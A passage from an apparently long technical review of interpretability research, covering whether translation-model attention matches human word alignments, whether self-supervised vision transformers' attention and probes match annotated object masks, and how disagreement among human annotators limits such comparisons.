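| German to English | 31.5 | 22.7 | 20.9 | 55.7 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| English to German | 27.4 | 31.3 | 25.7 | 68.5 | 83.4 | 85.1 |

With the later reading, merging the two directions at layer 3 gave an error rate of 17.9%, about the same as the 17.8% for GIZA++ in this experiment. The usual reading, from layer 5, gave 28.1%. The later reading was also better for Chinese–English, at 20.2% compared with 28.9%, so its advantage isn't limited to closely related languages. Averaging over all layers would have hidden the result, since it gave 45.5% for German–English.

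If researchers try every layer and keep the one that best matches the human links, some of the match results from the selection itself. Chen and colleagues avoided this by choosing the layers at which the German-to-English and English-to-German models agreed most. They chose layer 3 this way, without using human links, and it also had the lowest error rate.

Luong and colleagues had mentioned the same timing issue in a footnote. They assigned the weights to the input word for most of their scoring functions and to the output word for one. Timing might also explain Koehn and Knowles's displaced links, although they used a different type of model.

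In the later reading, the weights link "know" to "sais" only after the model has written "know", so they can't be the reason it chose that word. Their match with human links shows that the model locates the source of a word it has just written, perhaps to keep track of its place in the sentence. Only the weights from the usual reading could have influenced the choice, and they match human links less well.

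### Changing the weights

Whether attention explains a model's output is a separate question from whether it matches an alignment. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace examined the first question in text classifiers. They shuffled a trained model's attention weights and also searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that still gave nearly the same prediction. If such weights exist, other weights can produce nearly the same output, and it is hard to see why a heat map of the original ones should count as the explanation.

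In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) applied this idea to German-to-English translation, where a model chooses among some 50,000 words instead of a few labels. They changed the attention weights for one translated word at a time and checked whether the model produced the same word. Function words are words like "the" and "of", while content words include most nouns and verbs.

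| Change to the weights | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 33% | 6% |
| All made equal | 53% | 11% |
| Highest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the above leaves the word unchanged | 68% | 21% |
| Only the most attended word kept | 71% | 83% |
| All set to zero | 9% | 0% |

Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention can't reliably explain the model's choices. That seems right for function words, and especially for the marker that ends a sentence, which survived at least one of the first three changes 94% of the time. For content words the table points the other way. None of the three changes preserved 79% of them, while the most attended source word was enough by itself to produce 83%. (The 21% is a lower bound, since other changes might have preserved more words.)

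Their main example also has another explanation. The model translated "verfügbar" as "accessible" while attending mostly to "verfügbar", and it still wrote "accessible" when they moved the attention to "alle". But "alle" comes directly before "verfügbar", and the encoder reads in both directions, so its representation of "alle" probably contains information about "verfügbar" too. Moving attention to another word therefore doesn't necessarily remove the information.

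Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They argued that whether attention explains a model's output depends on what one means by an explanation, and that if a second set of weights gives the same result, the first can still be an explanation, though not the only one. They also objected to replacing the attention weights in a trained model, because the model learned them together with the rest of the model. Alternative weights undermine the claim that the model had to attend to a particular word to produce its output, but not the claim that attending to that word contributed.

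As Li summarises a later study of Transformers by Ferrando and Costa-jussà, attention only sometimes matched the alignment but largely explained the model's predictions. In the middle of a fixed phrase such as "ladies and gentlemen", the model relied on the words it had already generated, and its attention often went to the final full stop or the end-of-sentence marker. Ferrando and Costa-jussà conjecture that the model uses these positions to skip the source sentence when it isn't needed. This would explain why Zenkel and colleagues found so much attention on punctuation, and those links would then be errors only by the annotators' standard.

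### Large language models that translate

Most current language models have no separate encoder. The source sentence, the instruction to translate and the translation so far form a single text, and the model can attend to any earlier part of it. *AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) nevertheless uses attention in Google DeepMind's Gemma-4 E4B to translate speech while the speaker is still talking. It accepts a translated word only if the word's attention peaks on a source word that the speaker has already finished, with a tolerance of one position.

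To find suitable heads, they had another language model, GPT-5-mini, align the words in a set of translated sentences. They then kept the eight heads per language pair whose most attended source word most often matched these alignments. In a small diagnostic sample, even these heads directed only 17% of their attention to source words and 81% to other parts of the prompt, such as the instruction and the translation so far. The alignment appears only after one selects the heads and ignores their attention to everything outside the source sentence.

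Fuxa and Macháček's system scored better than the organisers' baseline for German and Italian in a 2026 translation contest, but had mixed results for Chinese. This shows that the signal is usable, but it doesn't show that Gemma relies on it to translate, because Fuxa and Macháček read the weights without changing them. Their system also differs from the baseline in other ways.

In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) intervened on the attention heads of LLaMA-2-7B. They gave the model prompts to translate single words, such as "English: cloud" followed by the Chinese word for "Chinese", and replaced one head's output at a time with that head's output on a similar prompt that didn't ask for a translation. Fewer than 5% of the heads noticeably affected the correct answer. Some of these attended mainly to the source word, others to the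 language labels or neighbouring words. Disabling the most important heads sharply reduced accuracy from English to Chinese, while disabling random heads changed it by at most about two percentage points.

These heads matter for translating single words. But Zhang and colleagues avoided full sentences, whose words don't correspond one to one, and a test with only one source word can't show whether a head selects the right word from several. The comparison prompt in their main example also keeps "cloud" and replaces only the target language with "Nothing", so the comparison identifies heads that respond to the translation request, not necessarily heads that select the right source word. A direct test would take heads that track alignment in full sentences, move their attention from one source word to another, and check whether the model then translates the other word.

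## Object boundaries in self-supervised vision models

Researchers have also compared attention with human annotation in computer vision. In some models that learn from unlabelled photographs, a map of the attention weights resembles an annotator's *mask*, which marks all the pixels that belong to the main object. Dividing an image into such regions is called *segmentation*.

### Patches and training without labels

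A *vision transformer* divides an image into a grid of square *patches* and processes them much as a language model processes words. For example, a 224 × 224 pixel image divided into 16 × 16 pixel patches has 14 × 14 = 196 of them. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds information about the patch's position, and passes the lists through a series of layers. It also has a *summary token*, an extra list that belongs to no patch and collects information from the whole image.

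In every layer, several attention heads move information between patches. For each patch i, with activations hᵢ, a head computes a *query* W_Q hᵢ, a *key* W_K hᵢ and a *value*. The attention weight from patch i to patch j depends on the dot product of i's query and j's key. Patch i then receives the average of all the patches' values, weighted by its attention to each patch.

A supervised vision model learns from labels such as "dog", while self-supervised training creates a task from the images themselves. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, introduced a method called DINO, which trains two copies of a network, a *student* and a *teacher*, on different crops of the same photograph. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones. Training adjusts the student's weights θₛ to bring its output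 closer to the teacher's, and the teacher's weights θₜ slowly follow:

θₜ ← mθₜ + (1 − m)θₛ,

where m starts at 0.996 and rises to 1. Both outputs come from the summary token. The two networks could agree perfectly by giving the same output for every photograph, so DINO adjusts the teacher's outputs to prevent that.

Nothing in this procedure refers to objects. But a small crop of a dog's ear and a large crop of the whole scene may have little in common except the dog, which could be why the network learns to pick it out.

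### Attention that outlines objects

Caron and colleagues took the summary token's attention in the last layer, kept the patches with the most attention until these held 60% of the total, and compared this region with annotated masks. If A is the model's region and B the annotated one, their overlap is

J = |A∩B| / |A∪B|.

Suppose A has 40 patches, B has 50, and they share 30. Together they cover 60 patches, so J is 50%. The table gives the percentage overlap for the best attention head on photographs from PASCAL VOC, an annotated collection.

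| Patch size | Random weights | Trained with labels | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 22.0 | 27.3 | 45.9 |
| 8 pixels | 21.8 | 23.7 | 44.7 |

Training with labels barely improves on the score of random weights, while DINO doubles it. Other self-supervised methods do about as well as DINO; MoCo-v2, for example, scored 46.3.

Random weights may be too easy a baseline, because photographers tend to put the main object in the middle. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) averaged DINO's attention over 5,000 photographs and found a blob in the centre, which they attribute to this habit. A fixed blob in the centre of every image would probably also overlap many masks, and would be a stricter baseline than random weights.

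The contrast with supervised models also depends on the layer. Walmer and colleagues measured the overlap in all 12 layers of models trained in six different ways. In every model, it levelled off between layers 3 and 6. In the models trained with labels or captions, it then fell around the middle of the network, where their attention turned into sparse, repeating patterns unrelated to the scene. Their earlier layers were much closer to those of the self-supervised models. A supervised model may therefore separate objects from the background and then stop showing this in its attention. Outlines can also appear in attention maps without self-supervision. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) found them in a differently designed transformer trained with labels.

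The summary token may also be the wrong place to look for objects. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* that because this token has to summarise the whole image, its attention also goes to things other than objects. They instead compared the patches' queries, keys and values directly. Four of the 12 heads in the last layer carried little information about objects, while many heads in earlier layers carried a lot. Combining the useful heads improved a standard method of locating objects by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points.

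All these results concern the difference between objects and background. In a photograph of two dogs, a region that covers both can overlap the annotation well even if the model doesn't distinguish one dog from the other.

### Do two patches belong to the same object?

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested for this distinction with a probe that takes two patches and predicts whether they lie on the same object. For patches with activations x and y, it computes

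P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b),

where the function σ turns any number into a probability. Training fits the matrix W and the number b to annotated pairs. The probe is *quadratic* because it multiplies numbers from one patch by numbers from the other.

A linear probe, which scores each patch separately and adds the two scores, can't reliably tell whether two patches belong to the same object. Suppose one activation is +1 on every patch of the first dog and −1 on every patch of the second. Two patches from the same dog add up to 2 or −2, while patches from different dogs add up to 0, so no single threshold on the sum separates the two cases. Multiplying the activations does separate them, because the product is 1 for the same dog and −1 for different dogs.

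Attention scores have the same form as the probe's, since the product of a query and a key is hᵢᵀW_QᵀW_Khⱼ. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) points out that W is learned from same-object labels, while W_Q and W_K are already in the model. Li and colleagues also tried the model's own matrices from the next layer, fitting only b. The probe with a learned W did better, so the labels contribute something to its score.

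The study used ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes, to test several large models, including DINOv2, the successor to DINO; CLIP, which learns to match images with captions; and a masked autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The table also shows how much of the gap between this baseline and 100% each probe closes.

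| Model | Best accuracy | U above 72.6% | U above 77.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Trained with labels | 84.2 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Masked autoencoder | 76.3 | 0.14 | −0.04 |

A probe would reach 90.2% accuracy if it recognised every different-object pair but only 64% of the same-object pairs. That's still a substantial result, but less impressive than "over 90%" sounds.

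The last column uses a stricter floor from the paper's appendix, a rule that labels two patches "same" whenever the distance between them is below a threshold. It isn't clear from the description whether the distance is measured in the image or between activations. If it's measured in the image, the masked autoencoder's probe does no better than a rule that ignores what the patches show. If it's measured between activations, the floor is specific to one model, and the comparison with the others is only rough.

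Li and colleagues conclude that models acquire the same-object signal from certain kinds of training, since a masked autoencoder has nearly the same architecture as the others. Yet Walmer and colleagues found that a masked autoencoder's attention overlaps objects about as well as DINO's. The two findings are compatible because separating foreground from background doesn't require separating one object from another.

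### Three red cars and a boat

The quadratic probe also did better than a probe that predicted each patch's object class and compared the predictions. Li and colleagues infer that the model encodes individual objects as well as classes. To test this directly, they made an image of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. Through the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe got better at identifying which object each patch belonged to. In later layers, it increasingly treated all the red cars as one object.

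The model can tell identical cars apart only by where they are. Li and colleagues prove that an attention layer gives two patches the same output if they have the same content and position information. They also found that patch coordinates became harder to read from the activations late in the network, where the probe confused the cars.

In another test, they used four identical cars and subtracted each patch's activations in one car from those of the matching patch in another. The differences formed a separate cluster for each pair of cars, which they take as a sign of a compact code for object identity. But the cars also differ in position, so a code for "farther to the right" could produce the same clusters.

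### Shuffling the same-object signal

To test whether the signal matters, Li and colleagues intervened on layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They used the trained probe to isolate the part of each patch's activations that carries the same-object signal, and randomly shuffled these parts among the patches of the same image. They then trained new linear classifiers for segmentation on the altered activations. The table gives the average overlap with the annotation, in percent, and the image-level part of the model's own training loss, where lower is better.

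| Share of patches shuffled | None | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation by class | 44.1 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| Segmentation by individual object | 35.1 | 31.4 | 28.2 |
| Training loss | 0.618 | 0.659 | 0.675 |

A second experiment did the opposite, replacing each patch's signal with the average over its annotated object. This raised the score for individual objects to 37.0 but slightly lowered the score for classes, to 43.6.

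The rise in training loss is the best evidence that the model uses the signal, because the loss measures performance on the model's own task rather than a new classifier's. But shuffling any part of the activations between patches might raise the loss by a similar amount. In Elazar and colleagues' work on BERT, deleting random directions sometimes hurt performance nearly as much as deleting the chosen ones, and Li and colleagues report no comparable control with random directions. The second experiment feeds the correct masks into the activations, so better segmentation of individual objects is unsurprising. Li and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between the signal and segmentation performance.

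The probe's scores also correlated modestly with the attention weights in the next layer (0.16 and 0.20 in two middle layers). This fits the idea that the signal guides attention, but the correlation could also arise if both depend on how similar two patches look.

### A signal that fades with distance

In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) used the same kind of probe to test what the signal consists of. If the activations encoded which object each patch belongs to, the probe should link two patches of a train equally well whether they are neighbours or at opposite ends.

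Singal trained the probe on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. The next table shows how likely the probe is to link two patches of the same object in DINOv3-Large, DINOv2's successor. Sizes and distances are in patches.

| Distance | Object size 8–16 | 16–32 | 32–64 | 64 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3–6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 6–10 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
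| 10–15 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 15–22 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The probability falls down each column but hardly changes along each row, at least at short distances. Distance therefore matters more than size. (For the smallest objects, the distant pairs can only come from thin objects or ones split into pieces, so shape may play a part as well.) The formula

P = a·exp(−d/λ) + c

fits the decline well. Here d is the distance, a is the strength of the part that fades, λ is how quickly it fades, and c is what remains at long distances. On COCO, another annotated collection, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 beyond 15 patches, with λ about 5.5 and c about 0.43. The fading part thus shrinks to 37% of its initial strength after 5.5 patches and to 14% after 11.

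The decline appeared with three kinds of probe in both DINOv2 and DINOv3, though its size depended on the probe. In DINOv3, the drop from near to far pairs was 0.19 with the quadratic probe and 0.44 with a small neural network. CLIP showed the same pattern. In a masked autoencoder, the probe barely distinguished same-object pairs from different-object pairs, so its performance had little room to decline.

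Accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for those of 64 or more. Singal attributes the drop to distance, since large objects contain more distant pairs. Distance can't fully explain the 97.5%, because even the closest pairs in the table reach only 0.74. The layer, or something particular to very small objects, must also contribute.

Singal accepts that some decline is expected, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. c is more informative because it reflects a link that remains between distant patches of the same object. Singal argues that this link is their category.

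### Confusing objects of the same class

If the probe links patches by category, it should also link patches from two different dogs. Singal compared patch pairs from two objects of the same class with patch pairs from objects of different classes. The correct answer was "different" for every pair, but the probe's accuracy on same-class pairs was lower by 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3.

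Objects of the same class might be closer together in photographs. To rule this out, Singal grouped the pairs by distance, measured the gap within each group and averaged the gaps. An invented example shows why this helps. The table gives the share of pairs that a probe wrongly links.

| Pairs | Near | Far | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class (80% of pairs near) | 30% | 12% | 26.4% |
| Different classes (20% of pairs near) | 20% | 2% | 5.6% |

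The raw gap is 20.8 points, but it is only 10 at either distance. The rest arises because same-class pairs are mostly near. In the real data, matching hardly changed the gap, which was 12.6 points with distance held equal and 13.1 with size held equal.

The same procedure did remove another effect. The probe seemed to do 8 to 10 points better on partly hidden objects, but these tend to be larger, and the advantage disappeared when size was held equal. Since the matching can expose a false effect, the same-class gap that survived it is more credible.

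Two dogs also look alike, so any rule based on similarity will sometimes mistake them for one object. Singal tested this with *cosine similarity*, which is high when two patches have activations in similar proportions. Classifying patches as the same object above a certain similarity gave a same-class gap of only 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3. The trained probe's gap is more than twice as large, so raw similarity doesn't explain the probe's gap.

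The extra confusion may still come partly from the probe. If most of the different-object pairs in its training data also differ in class, the probe can easily score well by learning to detect class. Structural probes similarly favour short links because most links in their training sentences are short. Training on pairs from different objects of the same class would show whether a probe can avoid the confusion.

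The evidence that c reflects category is indirect. Singal measured c and the same-class gap at four depths in each model and found that they tended to rise and fall together. In DINOv3 both were highest at the earliest depth tested, while in DINOv2 the gap peaked one step after c. Singal calls this illustrative, and four points per model are too few for a stronger claim. The value of c also means little by itself. A score of 0.43 is slightly closer to "different" than to "same", and we can conclude from c that distant patches of one object remain linked only if distant patches of different objects score lower.

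### Objecthood, or nearness plus category

If activations contained only each patch's rough position and category, a probe could still usually identify which patches belong to the same object by linking nearby patches of the same category. It would connect a dog's ear to its paw and separate the dog from the sofa, but it would fail to link the two ends of a long train and would merge two dogs lying side by side.

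Singal's findings fit this description, but some of Li and colleagues' pictures fit it less well. In one, the probe distinguished overlapping deer and linked parts of a single deer that were not connected in the image. A few pictures can't establish how often this happens.

The same-class gap can't settle the question either. All the pairs in that comparison come from different objects, so it measures how much a shared category leads the probe to link patches wrongly, not whether the probe can use other information. A better test would take pairs of patches with the same class and the same distance, and check whether the probe links those on one object more often than those on two. If it does, the activations contain something closer to what the annotators meant by an object; otherwise, nearness and category explain the match.

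Models need position here to tell identical cars apart. Some decline with distance is consistent with a model representing objects, because people, too, are faster to judge that two dots lie on the same object when the dots are close together.

Even a model that clearly succeeds on this test might not encode binding information, which *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as information about which *features* belong to the same object, such as that the circle is the blue thing. The model could encode which patches belong together without encoding which features do.

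### Patterns on white noise

DINO's successors raise the opposite problem. DINOv2 and DINOv3 do better than DINO on many tasks with trained classifiers, but their raw activations match annotated objects much less well. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, traced this to patterns that the models produce even when the image contains nothing.

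They gave each model an image of white noise, in which every pixel is random, and collected the patches' keys from the last layer. They then found the directions along which these keys varied most. Each direction assigns a number to every patch, which makes a map of the image. To measure whether neighbouring patches had similar numbers, they used Moran's I:

I = (N / W) · Σ wₐᵦ cₐ cᵦ / Σ cₐ².

Here N is the number of patches, cₐ is the number for patch a, wₐᵦ is 1 if patches a and b share an edge and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of all wₐᵦ. The result is near 1 for a smooth pattern, near 0 for a random one and −1 for a checkerboard.

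Noise has no spatial pattern, so any pattern in the map must come from the model. DINO's maps showed faint gradients, while DINOv3's showed smooth waves across the whole image. Lin and colleagues call this pareidolia, after the tendency to see faces in random shapes. In DINOv3-B, the base-size model, only 13 of 768 directions had such patterns, but they accounted for 65% of the variation between patches in real photographs. In DINOv2-B, 62 directions had them and accounted for 53% of the variation.

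This matters for *object discovery*, a task in which a program must draw a box around an object without training on labels. One such program, TokenCut, compares the patches' keys by cosine similarity and splits the patches into two groups. If a few directions account for most of the variation, they largely determine which patches count as similar, whatever the photograph shows. With DINOv3-B, TokenCut returned the same box for 50 different noise images.

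### Scaling the patterns down

Lin and colleagues then scaled down the keys along each of these directions so that their variance on noise matched v₀, the median variance of the remaining directions. For a direction with variance vⱼ, they multiplied the keys' component along it by √(v₀/vⱼ), so a component with 100 times the median variance shrinks to a tenth of its size. The table shows the percentage of images in which TokenCut's box overlapped an annotated one by at least 50%.

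| Model | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-B | 68.7 | 72.3 | 59.0 |
| DINOv2-B | 47.7 | 53.8 | 40.4 |
| DINOv2-B, scaled | 65.4 | 69.7 | 55.6 |
| DINOv3-B | 42.5 | 47.5 | 27.0 |
| DINOv3-B, scaled | 68.1 | 73.4 | 58.7 |

DINOv3-B's poor match with the annotation therefore doesn't mean it lacks information about objects. The correction can't have supplied that information, because its directions and scales come from a single noise image, without any photographs or labels. Scaling down 13 random directions instead left the score at 42.6.

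They also tested the explanation in reverse by adding DINOv3-B's pattern to DINO-B's keys. When the pattern's share of the variation was close to its share in DINOv3-B, object discovery fell to about DINOv3-B's level. Adding the pattern with its values randomly shuffled across the patches did just as much damage, so the harm comes from the pattern's share of the variation, not from its arrangement across the patches.

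The way researchers read a model can therefore hide structure as well as create it, as with the attention weights that showed a good word alignment only when read one step later. The choice of head also matters in DINOv3-B, where the head least affected by the patterns scored 71.5 by itself on a separate set of VOC07 photographs, compared with 67.8 for all the heads after scaling. In DINOv2, every head was affected, and using one head didn't help. Rawlekar and colleagues' method of combining heads doesn't reliably help either. In Lin and colleagues' tests on DINOv2 and DINOv3, it changed the VOC07 score by between −5.0 and +6.0 points.

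Trained probes are less vulnerable because they can learn to give the troublesome directions less weight. A linear classifier on DINOv3-B scored 51.7 on segmentation with or without the correction. Learned weighting may also explain why DINOv2 did best with Li and colleagues' learned matrix, although it does badly when a program compares its raw keys. Singal's similarity baseline is also somewhat in doubt. If similar patterns dominate the activations used there, cosine similarity may have shown a small same-class gap because it measured the patterns more than the objects. Repeating that comparison after scaling the patterns down would test this.

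The patterns appear to come from the training objective. DINO's loss applies only to the summary token, whereas DINOv2 and DINOv3 also learn to predict the activations of hidden patches from the visible ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that this teaches a model strong priors about what a patch should contain, which then show up on noise. They trained two small models that differed only in this extra loss. Only the model with the loss kept strong patterns through to the last layer, and it scored 5.6 points lower on object discovery. But it classified photographs more accurately (69.7% compared with 66.3%) when each was labelled according to the most similar labelled photographs. A model can therefore match object annotations less well and still have learned more useful features.

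## Outlines on which people disagree

The overlap scores in the previous section treat a single annotated mask as correct. But two people who outline the same object rarely draw the same mask, and sometimes they disagree on how many objects there are. If the annotation is uncertain, a match or mismatch with it is weaker evidence about the model.

### Comparing two outlines

The overlap J is usually known as *intersection over union* (IoU), or mask IoU when it covers whole masks. It counts all pixels equally, and most pixels of a large object lie in its interior, where there is little to disagree about. Cheng, Girshick and colleagues (2021), in *Boundary IoU*, proposed a measure that counts only pixels near the edge. For two masks G and P, if G_d is the part of G within d pixels of G's outline, and P_d is the same for P, then

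boundary IoU = |G_d∩P_d| / |G_d∪P_d|.

Suppose one person outlines a square, and another draws the outline two pixels further in on every side. With d = 5, the scores are:

| Side of the first square | Mask IoU | Boundary IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 96² / 100² = 0.92 | (96² − 90²) / (100² − 86²) = 0.43 |
| 20 pixels | 16² / 20² = 0.64 | (16² − 10²) / (20² − 6²) = 0.43 |

The outlines are equally far apart in both cases, but only boundary IoU gives them the same score. Cheng and colleagues show a real example in which annotators outlined a fridge and a much smaller wing twice each. The mask IoU was 0.97 for the fridge and 0.81 for the wing, while the boundary IoU was 0.87 and 0.81 respectively.

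The choice of d determines how much a disagreement between outlines lowers the score. Cheng and colleagues set d to 2% of the image's diagonal, about 15 pixels, because at that width two experts' outlines of the same objects had a median boundary IoU above 0.9.

### How much outlines differ

COCO and LVIS are collections of masks that different annotators drew for the same photographs. In *Sfumato Supervision*, Kimhi, Rivlin and Baskin (2024) compared 57,962 pairs of masks for the same objects, with d again set to 2% of the diagonal.

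| Objects | Mask IoU | Boundary IoU |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.823 | 0.730 |
| Small (area below 32² pixels) | 0.769 | 0.768 |
| Large (area of at least 96² pixels) | 0.879 | 0.632 |

The masks agree better on large objects by mask IoU, but better on small objects by boundary IoU. The two measures nearly coincide for small objects because the 15-pixel band used for boundary IoU covers almost the whole mask. For large objects, the shared interior raises mask IoU, while coarse edges lower boundary IoU. COCO's outlines typically have fewer than half as many corner points as those in LVIS. Since agreement between two experts can exceed 0.9, much of the disagreement probably comes from how people drew the outlines rather than from what they could see.

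A better drawing tool and more time also improve agreement. In *Large-scale interactive object segmentation with human annotators*, Benenson, Popov and Ferrari (2019) asked annotators to paint near-perfect masks with a brush. Two masks of the same object had an average IoU of 90%, compared with about 80% reported earlier for COCO's outlines. Human agreement on outlines therefore depends on the tool and the instructions as well as on the objects.

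These differences are too small to explain the modest overlap between DINO's attention and annotated masks, which was 45.9% for the best head. Disagreement about which boundaries exist is a bigger problem. *A Meta-Theory of Boundary Detection Benchmarks* (Hou, Yuille and Koch, 2013) studied BSDS300, a standard set of photographs in which several people had drawn the boundaries they saw, and found that 30.88% of the boundaries were each drawn by only one annotator.

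Hou and colleagues paired these single-annotator boundaries with an algorithm's "false alarms", boundaries it had found but no annotator had drawn. Five viewers judged which boundary in each of 100 pairs was stronger, and they chose the false alarm in 44% of comparisons. If the two kinds were equally strong, they would choose it about half the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the single-annotator boundaries may have been no stronger than the false alarms. An algorithm can therefore lose points for finding boundaries that people consider as strong as some annotated ones.

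### Carelessness, instructions and ambiguity

Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, inspected thousands of COCO's masks and found errors with different causes. The drawing tool could not cut holes, so masks of scissors cover the holes in the handles. Some masks of a television include the figurines in front of it and others leave them out, which Singh and colleagues attribute partly to inadequate instructions. Annotators also overlooked some objects and sometimes put several bananas in one mask.

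Having people label the same items again can reveal carelessness. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) did this for positive and negative tweets, and people agreed with themselves more than with each other in all but one of its datasets. Someone who changes their answer may have been careless or undecided. When people repeat their own answers but differ from each other, telling them to be more careful won't help them agree.

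Clearer instructions might reduce disagreement. Benenson and colleagues asked 30 novices questions such as whether a handle is part of a bottle or a load is part of a truck, and the answers split close to 50/50. For their main project, they wrote rules on such questions for 200 kinds of object and displayed the rules while annotators worked.

Rules like these create agreement by requiring one of the possible answers. In *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (Darkhalil, Shan and colleagues, 2022), a collection of annotated kitchen videos, the mask of an open cupboard includes the unused objects inside it. A model that separated unused plates from the cupboard would not match the annotation, even if it outlined the plates correctly.

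Humblot-Renaux, Ismiroglou and Pedersen (2026), in *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images*, asked 104 volunteers to outline objects in underwater scenes without such rules, deliberately leaving particular objects undescribed. Even in clear water, people disagreed about whether to leave out the hole in a mug's handle, whether touching objects were one object, and which objects were worth outlining. Twelve of the 79 people who saw a clear image outlined a LEGO baseboard, which counted as an error because the reference did not include it. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues call such choices "arguably reasonable". They add that the causes of disagreement are hard to identify unless annotators explain their decisions.

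### Two readings behind one majority

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) distinguishes errors, such as slips of attention, from *human label variation*, in which more than one label is plausible. Most datasets keep only the majority label and so lose this distinction.

Suppose ten annotators look at photographs of loaded trucks and judge whether the truck and its load are one object. Six always say "one", because the truck and load move together. Four always say "two", because the load can be removed. Now take two models, one that always answers "one" and one that always answers "two":

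| Reference | Agreement of the "one" model | Agreement of the "two" model |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all ten annotators | 100% | 0% |
| Majority of three random annotators | 67% | 33% |
| One random annotator | 60% | 40% |

The "two" model looks completely wrong when compared with the majority of all ten annotators, although it matches four of them perfectly. If only three people label each photograph, "two" is the majority reading in 40 of the 120 possible groups. The reference then switches between readings from one photograph to the next, even though every annotator was consistent, so no model that always uses one reading can match it on every photograph.

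Plank recommends also comparing a model's probabilities with the whole spread of human answers. A model that gives "one" a probability of 0.6 would then do well. But the spread would be the same if all ten annotators were undecided and each said "one" 60% of the time. Telling these cases apart requires each annotator's labels, which Plank urges researchers to publish. Some annotation schemes also let people record their doubts directly, as with the "possible" links in word alignment, but an ordinary mask has no equivalent.

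### Estimating a ceiling

With enough annotators, one can estimate the highest score a model could reach. If a share p(y) of people would label an item y, a single answer can match a random person's label at most as often as the largest p(y). The highest possible score is the average of this largest share over all items. In the truck example, it is 60%.

Using few annotators makes the estimated ceiling too high. Of the 120 possible groups of three annotators, 24 agree completely and the rest split two to one, so the largest share averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.73. Careless errors lower the estimate because they look like real disagreement.

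Inoshita (2026) tried to account for both problems in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, using texts that were each labelled for emotion by about 3.4 people on average. The method corrects for the small number of annotators and estimates how often labels are noise. It also uses one group of annotators to estimate the ceiling and another to score the model, so that the same accidents in the labels don't affect both.

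The estimated share of a classifier's errors that no model could have avoided still ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%, depending on the statistical method. Inoshita concludes only that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable. For the outlines and boundaries discussed here, often only one or two people annotated each image, so a precise ceiling probably can't be estimated.

Many researchers treat inter-annotator agreement as the ceiling on model performance, but a model can exceed it. Suppose two annotators each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and make independent mistakes. They agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, while a perfect model agrees with each of them 90% of the time. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, confirmed in simulations that models can exceed human agreement,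 especially when annotators are noisy and judge by different standards.

### Learning the annotators' habits

A model can also exceed human agreement by learning how particular annotators label. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports that models sorting recordings of brain activity into normal and abnormal did better than the usual agreement between experts. The paper attributes this to the recordings having been labelled by a single team, whose judgement a model can learn to copy.

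Kimhi and colleagues found a similar effect with outlines. They trained the same network separately on COCO's annotations and on a reference set derived mainly from LVIS, then scored each version against both. The table shows average precision, which measures how well a model finds, names and outlines objects.

| Training annotations | Scored on the reference set | Scored on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set | 30.89 | 28.31 |
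| COCO | 30.45 | 29.83 |

Each version did better on the kind of annotation it was trained on, and two other networks showed the same pattern. A high score on COCO therefore partly reflects COCO's conventions. Scores on the reference set may also partly reflect that set's conventions, so the table alone can't show which model outlines objects better. But Singh and colleagues cite separate evidence that COCO scores can mislead. Human judges preferred the masks of SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, to those of a model trained on COCO, even though the latter scored higher on COCO.

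Annotators' habits can affect comparisons between different ways of reading a model. A probe trained on masks can learn those habits, and some of its advantage over DINO's attention maps may come from that. DINO never sees masks in training, so its attention maps can't reflect how annotators draw them.

### When annotators correct a machine

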